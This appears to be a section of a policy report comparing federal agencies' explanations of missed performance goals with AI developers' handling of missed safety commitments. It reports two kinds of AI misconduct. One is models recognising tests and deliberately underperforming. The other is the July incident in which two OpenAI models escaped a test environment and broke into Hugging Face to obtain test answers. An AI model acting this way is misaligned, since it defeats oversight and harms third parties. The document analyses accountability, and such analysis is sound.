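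A score of zero can also be misleading. If a model fails all 60 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be about 5%, by the common rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of attempts. At that rate, someone who tried 50 times would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). For a dangerous ability, a company should therefore also disclose how many attempts it assumes a determined user would make.

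Results also depend on how hard the testers try to bring out what the model can do, which researchers call elicitation. A model may score badly because it lacks a web browser, because the instructions are poor, or because its safety training makes it refuse. It may still have the ability, and an attacker might be able to remove all of these obstacles. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra, for instance, assumed the right tools and access. A test without those tools could have given a quite different result and still been accurate about what it tested. A low score is informative only if the company states what tools it supplied, how long specialists worked on improving the result, and whether they tested a version of the model without its refusals.

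The last limitation in the table, which traffic statistics don't share, is that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. It might act more carefully than it would in real use, or deliberately do badly on a task where success would trigger restrictions. In system cards from 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported signs that their models sometimes recognised tests. This problem most weakens tests of behaviour, such as whether a model will deceive its users when it has the chance. It matters less for a high score on a test of ability, because a model can't get one by faking a skill that it lacks.

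Companies can partly compensate by building tests out of real tasks, by searching the model's written reasoning and internal activity for signs that it recognises a test, and by comparing test results with behaviour in actual use. None of these methods is conclusive, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. The accuracy a company needs is also hard to state, because nobody yet knows how to turn "the model sometimes recognises tests" into a margin of error. A company can still report how often it saw signs of recognition and whether the model behaved differently in those cases.

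### Who should do the checking

A company's own staff know the most about its tests. They have access to the model without its safeguards and to the failed attempts, and they have the computing power to repeat the tests. Self-assessment can also be candid, as when the Department of Veterans Affairs wrote in its fiscal 2000 report that its data quality was not yet as good as it wanted. But the federal record gives little reason to rely on self-assessment alone, since none of 24 agencies declared a material inadequacy in a year when 11 inspectors general had concerns. An AI developer probably has a stronger motive than an agency to see its results favourably, because a finding that a model is dangerous can delay a product.

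Government testers do not depend on the developer for income, and they may have classified knowledge that a company lacks, for instance about nuclear weapons. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested models from several developers, in some cases before release. But where testing is voluntary, the company can decide which model the testers see and for how long. Government checks can also be slow. GAO's audit of clearance data ran from October 2023 to December 2025. In that time, a company that publishes a risk report every three to six months, as Anthropic has promised to do, would have issued at least four.

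A paid outside auditor can work to the company's schedule. The National Science Foundation hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers to check selected performance data for its fiscal 2000 report and how staff collected them. The firm concluded that any errors would be too small to change a reader's view of whether the foundation had met its goals. This is a useful standard for an auditor of AI tests because it allows small errors that don't affect the conclusion. But the audit covered only some of the foundation's data, and the foundation was paying for it.

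That payment creates a conflict of interest. An auditor who wants a contract renewed has a reason to phrase criticism gently or accept a narrow assignment, even if nobody asks for a favourable result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for independent audits of leading AI companies by non-profit or commercial organisations, proposes safeguards from finance and information security. Auditors would list their conflicts in a public register and disclose any financial or advisory ties. People who move between an auditor and a company it audits would have to observe a cooling-off period. Auditors would also be restricted in selling other services to the same company, so that they do not risk losing consulting work over a critical audit.

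AEF-1, an early standard for evaluations of frontier AI, already requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Disclosure lets readers discount an audit, and cooling-off periods help prevent favours between former colleagues, but neither makes the auditor less dependent on the developer. As long as the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor can lose the client. A public body could instead assign auditors and pay them from a fee on all large developers, though it would need enough expertise to choose well.

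Another objection to outside audits is that few people have the skills to do them, and many of those who do have worked for the companies they would examine. Giving auditors access to model weights or to detailed results on biological weapons also creates another way for that information to leak, which is why *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for auditors to have strong confidentiality practices. An audit can also give people false reassurance. Anthropic's planned yearly review, for example, covers only procedures, so a model could go through every required step and still be more capable than the tests showed.

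These arguments support limiting who sees the most sensitive material more than they support leaving companies to check themselves. The clearance audit suggests access matters about as much as independence. An auditor who receives only a published score can do little more than look for inconsistencies. The auditor could recalculate the score and repeat some tests with better tools if the company also provided records of every attempt, including the runs it left out of its system card.

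## Explaining a missed target: the federal record

When an agency misses a goal, it must explain the miss in its annual report. Congress set out this duty in a few lines and left agencies to decide how much to write. Several outside reviewers who read the reports in the 2000s found that agencies usually gave some kind of reason, often proposed no remedy, and in some cases reported a missed goal as met.

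### What section 1116(c)(3) requires

When an agency misses a goal, the U.S. Code requires it to explain why, provide "plans and schedules for achieving the established performance goal" and, if the goal is impractical or infeasible, say why and recommend what to do.

If the agency in the veterans example didn't have to give a cause, it could print 31,500 next to 30,000 and leave readers to guess what went wrong. It could also explain the past year convincingly and commit to nothing for the next if it didn't have to give plans. "Schedules" means it has to give dates, and "established" means its plans have to aim at the original 30,000, not an easier number. An agency may give up on a goal only if it openly argues that the goal is unrealistic and proposes something else, such as a lower target or a change in the law.

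The duty also applies to goals in the alternative form. A program that does better than the minimum but falls short of success has still missed its goal, and the agency has to explain why.

The law does not require evidence for the stated cause or set any standard for how full an explanation must be. It has no exemption for near misses, so a count of 30,001 homeless veterans would require an explanation just as 40,000 would. In practice, the agency also decides whether it met the goal.

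Agencies had to give much the same explanations before the 2010 rewrite. In *What Does the Annual Program Performance Report Contain?* (2002), OMB told them to explain each missed performance level and describe steps for reaching the goal in future.

### Ten years of scorecards

The longest record of how agencies handled this duty comes from the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University. For each fiscal year from 1999 to 2008, it graded the reports of 24 large agencies, which account for the vast majority of federal spending. A team scored each report from 1 to 5 on 12 criteria, including how easily the public could find the report, whether its goals were outcomes, and whether the agency explained its failures.

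Mercatus favors markets and is wary of government spending that shows no results. *10th Annual Performance Report Scorecard* (McTigue, Wray and Ellig 2009) describes its mission as studying how institutions "affect the freedom to prosper" and holding them accountable for it. McTigue, who directed the project, had earlier helped to restructure New Zealand's public sector as a cabinet minister. A team with this background might well grade agencies severely. It graded only the agencies' reports, not their results, and Cochran and colleagues warn readers not to assume that the agencies with the best reports did the most good. An agency that missed most of its goals could still score highly on the criterion for explaining misses if it explained each one well.

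After ten years of practice, most agencies still explained their missed targets poorly. *Best Practices in Fiscal Year 2008 Federal Performance Reports* (Ellig 2009) gave these explanations an average score of 2.67 for fiscal 2007 and 2.63 for fiscal 2008, where 3 is satisfactory. Across 24 reports, that drop amounts to one point on one report. Agencies had learned to make their reports easy to find, and accessibility averaged 4.38 in fiscal 2008.

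Scores for fiscal 2008 varied widely around the average. One report scored 1 and twelve scored 2, so the other 11 must have averaged about 3.5. Ellig found that in the weaker reports, agencies typically explained only some of their misses and often blamed the measure as too ambitious, arbitrary or based on inadequate data. Since agencies choose their own targets, blaming the measure is partly an admission of poor planning. In the best reports, agencies identified every shortfall and gave a plan and a timeline for fixing it. Some also included plans to improve where they had met the target.

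These scores are judgments, and the team raised its standards each year, at least in the early editions, so scores from different years are hard to compare. For fiscal 2001, the average score for explaining failures fell by more than 25%, the sharpest drop on any criterion. Cochran and colleagues thought the change of president was the most likely reason for the general decline in scores that year, but they could not rule out other causes, including their own stricter grading.

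### Clear reasons, thin reasons and goals marked "met"

Reviewers rated the explanations from the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, as the strongest for fiscal 2001. The agency clearly stated which goals it had missed and why, and it included criticism from its inspector general and GAO. Its task was fairly easy because its measures mostly covered workload, such as calls answered and the speed and accuracy of its processing. The same reviewers rated those measures among the worst for showing any effect on the public.

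An agency can usually find out why it answered too few calls, but it is much harder to find out why 31,500 veterans were homeless rather than 30,000. Judging agencies by the quality of their explanations could therefore encourage them to choose output goals, because misses are easier to explain, over outcome goals, which matter more.

The Department of Agriculture gave some of the weakest explanations, and Cochran and colleagues reported several of them in a single line each. The department said it missed its goal for rural jobs because of poor cost and budget assumptions, its goal for rural home loans because borrowers preferred other lenders, and its goal for rural water systems because states had used the money to meet "actual" needs.

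All of these reasons may be true, but they give readers little idea of what should change. Borrowers might have preferred other lenders because those lenders had become cheaper, in which case rural families may have needed the program less. Slow paperwork, which the department could fix, might also have put them off. Congress would want to respond differently in the two cases.

The Department of Agriculture also marked several goals as met when its own figures suggested otherwise. It claimed success on nutrition assistance after missing five of six targets, and on the US share of world agricultural trade after missing two of four targets by a wide margin. It also marked a goal on fire hazards in forests and grasslands as met, although it had missed all three targets.

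GAO's *Results-Oriented Management* (2002), a review of reporting on borders, floods, wetlands and wildfires, confirms the fire case. The Forest Service, part of the Department of Agriculture, reported that it had met its goal for land at high risk of fire, even though it had missed every indicator. For example, it had treated 1.4 million acres of hazardous vegetation against a target of 1.8 million. The service did explain some of these misses, citing drought and the difficulty of working near towns.

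Marking a missed goal as met does more damage than explaining the miss badly, because the agency then appears to owe no explanation. Section 1116(c)(3) applies to goals but does not state how many of a goal's targets an agency may miss before the goal counts as unmet. An agency could settle this in its annual plan by requiring that every target be met or by naming one target that determines whether the goal is met.

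### Reasons without remedies

In December 2002, GAO published a companion volume of *Results-Oriented Management* (2002) on drug control, family poverty, bank regulation and infectious disease. Senators had asked whether agencies gave reasonable explanations for the goals they missed in fiscal 2001, and whether their strategies were likely to help. GAO judged the explanations as written and did not check whether they were true.

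GAO found most of the reasons for missed targets adequate, but many agencies did not say how they would meet the targets. All four departments it reviewed on drug control gave explanations that appeared reasonable, but none discussed how it would reach the targets it had missed. The same was true of three agencies working on infectious disease. Agencies working on family poverty generally gave both explanations and plans. The Department of Labor, for instance, had missed a goal on wages and job retention for people leaving welfare, and proposed increasing the use of tax credits and continuing a pilot project that subsidised employers.

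| Agency and missed target | Reason it gave | Plan for reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Emergency Management Agency: 5% more flood insurance policies | The number of policies rose, but too few existing customers renewed | Advertisements about keeping insurance, renewal goals for insurers, and marketing to owners who had lapsed |
| Federal Reserve Board: complete all bank examinations due | Scheduling problems with state regulators left 17 unfinished | A new scheduling system, expected to solve part of the problem |
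| Interior: treat 1.4 million acres to restore natural conditions | Difficulty getting permits, and a shift of resources to active fires | None |
| Food and Drug Administration: inspect 90% of high-risk food businesses | Moved resources to the threat of mad cow disease, then breaking out in Europe | None |
| State: process a set number of immigrant visa cases | Heavy demand for visa numbers from people already in the country | Nothing specific |
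| Customs Service: raise air passengers' compliance with the law | Could not identify a cause | None, because its next plan was not ready |

The flood insurance case is the most useful because the remedy follows from the cause. The agency had found that it was losing existing customers, so it concentrated on renewals. If renewals had stayed low the next year, a reader could have concluded that the diagnosis or the remedy was wrong.

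The Federal Reserve Board's explanation is also specific, and the board did not claim that its new system would solve everything. The board believes that GPRA does not cover it, but it follows the act voluntarily. This is only one case, but it shows that an organisation can explain a missed target properly without a legal duty to do so.

The Food and Drug Administration deliberately missed its target so that it could move resources to a danger it judged greater. That decision may well have been right, but food businesses still needed inspecting, and the agency did not explain how it would catch up. When an agency misses a goal to pursue a different priority, readers need to know whether it has postponed the original work or abandoned it.

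GAO did not accept the Customs Service's answer on air passengers as a reasonable explanation. The service deserves some credit for not inventing a cause, but it did not say how it would look for one. An agency that cannot explain its failures may not understand its successes either, and Cochran and colleagues write that "its ability to claim credit for success is suspect".

Customs gave a better explanation for missing its target for marijuana seizures. It made fewer seizures than planned but seized more pounds of the drug than in any other year, and it believed that smugglers were moving larger loads. Readers can check the weight, which suggests that the number of seizures was a poor measure. Customs also suggested that the heightened border alert after September 11 might have deterred hundreds of people carrying small amounts. This is less convincing because the fiscal year ended 19 days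 after the attacks.

The State Department had a case for dropping its visa target. In comments on a draft of the review, it told GAO that the number of visas depended on demand, so it was not an accurate measure of the department's performance, and that it planned to replace the measure. Section 1116(c)(3) requires an agency to give this kind of argument in its own annual report, where Congress and the public can weigh it.

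The Department of Agriculture had planned to complete 81 flood-control structures in fiscal 2001. It blamed its miss on complex engineering, multiple sources of funding, bad weather and delays in getting land rights and permits, and wrote that many of the structures would be ready within months. Readers could have checked that prediction, but GAO found that the department's fiscal 2003 plan appeared to drop the target in favor of repairing old dams. Readers would have had to look elsewhere to learn whether the late structures were ever finished.

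Late data can also delay an explanation. The Administration for Children and Families, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, could not report on 18 of 23 indicators for three of its goals related to family poverty because it was still waiting for figures from states and other partners. In such cases, an agency can give a date for the missing figures and explain any missed targets then.

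### When agencies blame outside events

Reviewers disagreed most about explanations that pointed to causes outside an agency's control. The Department of Transportation missed its target for stopping or deterring migrants at sea, and explained that political and economic conditions in the United States and abroad had changed migration patterns. GAO accepted this explanation, partly because the department also listed steps the Coast Guard would take, such as making agreements with the countries migrants came from.

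Cochran and colleagues were more critical of the department's report as a whole. They objected that it tended to blame missed targets on external factors, and that the department's secretary claimed "excellent progress" in a year when it met only 57% of its targets. They made similar complaints about the State Department, the Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Small Business Administration, which blamed the recession. They found that the Department of Labor often blamed states and the organisations it funded.

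Both views are defensible. Migration depends on conditions in other countries, and an agency that works towards outcomes will often miss targets for reasons it did not cause. But a recession can explain almost any disappointing figure at a small-business agency. To make the explanation informative, the agency would need to show how much worse the economy was than its plan had assumed, and roughly how much of the shortfall this caused. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether the agency performed well in a bad year or would have missed the target anyway.

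Blaming a missed target on lack of money raises the same difficulty. Cochran and colleagues wanted agencies that blamed their budgets to explain precisely how more money would have solved the problem, and why they had not moved money from elsewhere.

### A kinder verdict, and little evidence since

The accounting firm KPMG was more positive about 27 reports for fiscal 2002. According to Government Executive's *Study*, a news account of KPMG's findings, agencies often gave detailed reasons for missing goals and strategies for getting back on track. Some of the difference from the earlier reviews may reflect real improvement, since Mercatus also found that reports generally improved that year. But many misses may still have gone unexplained, since "often" doesn't tell us how many were explained.

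A later example shows how little an agency could write about missed targets. The Administration for Children and Families' 2009 *Performance Measures with Slight Differences Table* uses a single statement for measures from more than ten programs, including Head Start and foster care. The agency wrote that it had set the targets at an approximate level, that "the deviation from that level is slight", and that overall performance did not suffer. The statement does not give the size or direction of any deviation, so a reader cannot tell from it which targets the agency missed.

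Nobody seems to have published a comparable assessment of agencies' explanations since the last Mercatus scorecard in May 2009. GAO's later reviews have covered other parts of the system, such as data quality and OMB's supervision. The best evidence on the duty to explain is at least 17 years old and predates the 2010 rewrite. Agencies may have improved since then, but the only good way to tell is to read their reports one by one.

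### What makes an explanation informative

One quick way to test an explanation is to ask whether it would fit a different missed target. A statement that the deviation was slight would fit any narrowly missed target, and a shortage of staff would fit almost any miss. The flood insurance explanation fits only a program that is losing existing customers.

Suppose the agency in the veterans example writes that economic conditions were difficult and that it will keep working with its partners. This gives a cause and, loosely, a plan, but a reader can't check either. With some more invented figures, the agency could instead write the following:

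- About 900 of the 1,500 homeless veterans above the target were in three cities where it opened rent-support offices five months late. Cities whose offices opened on time came close to their share of the target.
- It attributes the other 600 to rents, which rose by 9% when its plan had assumed 4%.
- All three offices are now open, and it expects to reach 30,000 at the fiscal 2029 count.

Here the agency gives the size of each cause, so readers can see whether the causes add up to the miss. It admits its own delay instead of blaming only the rise in rents. It also compares rents with the assumption in its plan, which lets readers judge whether the target was reasonable when it was set. The plan has a date, so anyone can check the 2029 count against it. A critical reader would still ask how the agency expects to reach 30,000 if rents keep rising, since opening the offices won't lower rents,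 but a reader of the vaguer version would not have known to ask this.

An agency may not have the evidence to say how much each cause contributed to a miss like this. The three cities might have had more homeless veterans for some other reason, perhaps the same high rents that made it hard to find office space. An agency without that evidence should give its best estimate and say how uncertain it is. If it does not know the cause at all, it can explain how it will find out. Agriculture did roughly this when it missed a target for salmonella on chickens. It said it was looking into why the rates kept fluctuating and might test more often where there were signs of a problem. GAO counted this as a reasonable explanation.

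Sometimes the measure is flawed, as it may have been with the marijuana seizures. An agency can then make a good case by showing the flaw and proposing a replacement. It should also publish the old figure next to the new one for a few years, so that readers can judge whether the new measure is better or just easier to meet.

The main objection to asking for all this is the amount of work. The Department of Health and Human Services had 1,055 targets in fiscal 2001, up from 683 two years earlier. If it missed a fifth of them, it would have to write more than 200 explanations, and few people would read them all. So it is understandable for an agency to cover a whole table of small deviations with a single statement.

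Having fewer goals would help. An agency could also set a margin for each target, based on the error in its data or on how much the figure normally varies from year to year. It would still list every miss with the target and the result, but would write a full explanation only for misses outside the margin. GPRA does not allow for this. If Congress or an AI developer adopted such a rule, the agency or developer would have to set its margins before it knew its results. Otherwise, it could widen them to cover its misses.

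## How AI developers have accounted for missed commitments

AI developers publish nothing like the list of missed goals in a federal agency's annual report. Most known cases of missed commitments came out because a company reviewed itself, insiders talked to reporters, or a watchdog group compared a company's safety framework with its conduct. These cases can't show how often developers miss their commitments, but they show how companies respond. GPRA offers a standard for comparison because it requires agencies to explain why they missed a goal and either give a dated plan for meeting it or argue openly for giving it up.

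### Anthropic's late evaluations

In October 2024, about a year after it first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reviewed how well it had complied and disclosed several shortfalls. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reports that staff finished one set of evaluations three days late. The company had also been unclear about how and where to note changes to its placeholder evaluations. In some tests, staff might have got slightly better results from the model with standard techniques, such as having it reason step by step.

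Anthropic wrote that it had used the three extra days to improve the evaluations, that the changed tests were more accurate than the placeholders, and that its models were still well below the thresholds. The first point gives a reason for the delay. The other two mostly explain why the shortfalls did little harm, which is useful to know but doesn't help prevent future ones.

Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better process for tracking compliance. It introduced a more flexible policy the same day but gave no date for the better tracking. Loosening a rule after breaking it deserves some suspicion, though a three-day delay is a weak reason for distrust. Anthropic also looked for these shortfalls without having been accused of any, which is unusual.

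### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work on controlling the most dangerous forms of AI, and pledged 20% of its computing power to the effort over four years. In May 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received it, according to people familiar with the team's work. According to Quartz's summary of the reports, OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and the team's share never came close to 20%. By the time Kahn's report appeared, OpenAI had disbanded the team, after both of the team's leaders resigned.

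According to Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share of computing power at about 1% to 2%. OpenAI technically had until mid-2027 to deliver the computing power, but it had closed the team that was supposed to use it.

OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later told the New Yorker that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". His statement gave no reason for the shortfall and no plan to make it up. The original reports rely on unnamed sources, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain. OpenAI could have removed that uncertainty by publishing one figure a year for the computing power the team received.

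### A dispute over what OpenAI had promised

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, argued that this rating required further safeguards, meant to stop a model from deceiving the company or sabotaging its research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. The group also accused OpenAI of breaking a California law that has required large developers to follow their own published frameworks since January.

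OpenAI denied the allegation. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, the company wrote that it had recently realised the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It promised to clarify this in future versions but gave no date.

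This defence depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for that. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. According to the system card, US government testers saw GPT-5.3-Codex still finding new results after tens of hours on hard cybersecurity tasks. That does not prove the critics right, because OpenAI had set no threshold for how much autonomy is too much.

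If the critics read the framework correctly, OpenAI appears, by its own account, to have fallen short of it. The company was monitoring internal use of the model only after the fact, and wrote that this would not adequately protect against the risks in question.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project's more persuasive point is that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The company knew about the problem by the day it released the model and could have published a corrected framework first. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

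OpenAI's position has much the same effect as an agency marking a missed goal as met, because under OpenAI's interpretation there was no miss to explain. But OpenAI at least published its interpretation, so others could dispute it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had just released, and the other was a stronger model that it had not yet released. They reached the internet through a previously unknown security flaw, then broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

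OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to "halt further development" of any model that reached the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Several experts in Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (2026) argued that the models appeared to have done enough to qualify as Critical.

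Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, also thought so on a plain reading. But he pointed out that another way to reach the Critical level involves finding flaws "of all severity levels", and the attack may not have included the most severe kind. When asked whether the models had reached the level, OpenAI did not answer, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

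The incident also weakened the defence OpenAI gave in February. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were now that long-range autonomy was no longer in doubt.

OpenAI gave a fuller account in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every test in which models used tools. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the model that escaped was not being monitored because the company had underestimated it.

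To address that cause, OpenAI began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tool-using tests of models at least as capable as Sol. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. By November 18, it was monitoring all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

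This explanation of the incident compares well with most of the federal examples. The cause it gives is specific and reflects badly on the company, and much of the remedy was already in force. But it does not establish whether OpenAI had broken its promise to halt. In September, OpenAI called Astra its first model at the Critical level, which implies that it had not classified the July models as Critical, but it has not explained why they did not meet that threshold.

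Astra, a separate model, was the clearer test of the promise. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out Critical abilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI had paused a significant number of Astra workloads until they could meet stricter security requirements. Workloads that already met them continued. This may well satisfy the framework, which required OpenAI to specify suitable standards before it resumed development, though a reader who took "halt" to mean stopping all work might disagree.

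OpenAI was also rewriting the framework by then. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. A company has good reason to update old rules as it learns more about the danger, but it also gains most from loosening a rule just as the rule begins to apply. OpenAI should therefore take particular care to explain any change to its promise to halt.

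### Missing risk tiers

OpenAI faced a simpler accusation in September. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, the company committed to assessing each new model in four risk categories and assigning it a tier from one to three in each. The categories are cyber offense, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), harmful manipulation and loss of control.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI gave no tiers in its system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law and pointed to the Preparedness Framework, under which it had tested these models.

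That reply does not explain why the tiers are missing. The Midas Project also objects that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face incident had just brought to public attention. OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them. If so, it could answer most of the criticism by publishing twelve numbers, one for each category in each release.

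| Commitment | Who raised the shortfall | Reason the company gave | Remedy | Date for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: finish evaluations on schedule | Anthropic | Used the extra days to improve them | More flexible rules and better tracking | New rules took effect at once; none for tracking |
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power for alignment | Unnamed insiders | None reported | None reported | None |
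| OpenAI: extra safeguards at High cyber ability | The Midas Project; OpenAI denies a miss | Ambiguous wording in its framework | Clearer wording | None |
| OpenAI: halt development at the Critical level | Outside experts, about the July models | Did not say whether the models qualified; admitted gaps in monitoring | Wider monitoring and stronger isolation | Partly in force by August 18 |
| OpenAI: risk tiers for each new model | The Midas Project; OpenAI says it complied | None for the missing tiers | None | None |

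OpenAI is one of the most closely watched AI companies and made several promises that outsiders could test, so its four entries don't show that it breaks more promises than its rivals. Breaches of vaguer promises would be harder to detect. Frontier safety documents leave much undefined. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every company it assessed a score below 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate.

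### Rewriting a commitment

A company can avoid missing a commitment by changing it before falling short. Agencies do the same when they revise a target in their next annual plan. The change can be the right decision, but readers need to know that it happened and why.

The most important example is version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up that unilateral promise in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which relies instead on recommendations for the whole industry and on the company's own Roadmap and Risk Reports.

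Anthropic said it based the change on more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. According to Zvi's summary of Anthropic's account, the policy had led the company to build stronger safeguards and had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. But it had not produced agreement on how dangerous particular models were, and governments had acted slowly. A company that stops alone while competitors continue may give up its influence without making the world much safer. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

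Zvi objects that Anthropic changed its requirements "somewhat when inconvenient". GovAI is more sympathetic to the change but notes that the Roadmap and Risk Reports still depend largely on self-reporting. Both points seem right. Anthropic argued publicly for the change and proposed an alternative, which is roughly what GPRA requires of an agency that finds a goal impractical. The change also showed that a company can drop this kind of promise when it no longer wants to keep it.

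A long public explanation can still leave out much of what changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and tracked 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For each material change, such as a narrower scope or a weaker obligation, Zhu checked whether someone reading only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

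Companies published an account for eight of the revisions, which together contained 392 material changes. Readers could not have identified 252 of these changes (64%) from the accounts. For 134 of the 252, companies mentioned the general subject but not the particular change or its direction. They did not mention the other 118 at all.

Most changes to existing commitments made them weaker. Companies changed 306 commitments across all twelve revisions, and weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them (75%). In their accounts of the revisions, they failed to identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold partly as AI progress doubling in pace from 2020–2024 rates. It removed both the number and the dates, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

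Zhu counted 86 material changes in version 3 of Anthropic's policy. Readers of the announcement could not have identified 58 of them, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published comparisons showing every altered word for five other revisions, but not for this one, its largest. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published no account of any of its four revisions, which contained 88 material changes. Of these, 43 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment.

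These figures depend on many fine judgments. A language model did the initial coding and the reliability checks, and nobody besides Zhu coded the changes by hand. The models' codings often differed on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, but were much more consistent on the change's direction. Counting by document section instead of by individual commitment lowers the main figure from 64% to 49%. Zhu does not claim that companies hid changes on purpose, since the people who write the announcements may simply be most enthusiastic about what they have added.

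Still, the problem is large by any of these counts. Changes to a framework are harder to spot than changes to a numerical target, because a reader may have to compare dozens of pages of prose. Companies also replaced nine files in Zhu's collection without giving them a new version number, so readers had no obvious reason to look for changes. In two of those files, the changes were material.

### Scoring the White House commitments

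These examples came to light one by one or concern changes to a single kind of document. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies that made the same eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The commitments covered subjects such as testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. The government did not set up any system to monitor them.

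The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussing them with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%.

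A low score means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. It does not prove that the company broke the commitment, because companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight. This distinction matters most for the security of model weights, where the average score was just 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The study also gives this average as 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) Companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret, but for each of the three security indicators, at least one company had disclosed something, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

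High scores can mislead as well. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because half of them received credit despite making no models that produce either. Some commitments were also vague. Companies had promised to work on "protecting children", for example, and Meta received the point for its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

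All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the test for sharing information with the government, and no company had publicly shown that it was helping citizens understand the technology. No company had to explain its gaps. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making such commitments, companies report what they have done about each one. If the White House had required this in 2023, the researchers could have told apart the companies that did nothing and those that acted but didn't disclose it.

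### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 group of large economies has since tried regular reporting, though without targets. Its Hiroshima AI Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, launched a framework for organisations to report how they apply the code. They answer 39 questions in seven areas, including risk assessment, security and internal governance. The OECD publishes the answers and encourages organisations to update their reports every year.

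The OECD published the first 19 reports around the beginning of May 2025 and had received 24 by late November. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews all 24 and draws on interviews and a survey of 110 people in the field. The reporting organisations ranged from developers of large models to telecommunications companies. Nine were Japanese, seven were American, and three of the 24 had fewer than ten employees.

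This variety was possible because the framework has no page limit or fixed format, and organisations could skip questions that did not apply to them. Some also found the exercise useful internally because it made them clarify who was responsible for what and notice gaps in their policies.

The same freedom made the reports hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten also covered particular models, and one focused on its models. Some of the large developers, which had the most resources to answer in detail, mainly referred readers to documents they had already published. If a company later changes a linked page, readers may lose the earlier answer and find it difficult to track the company from year to year.

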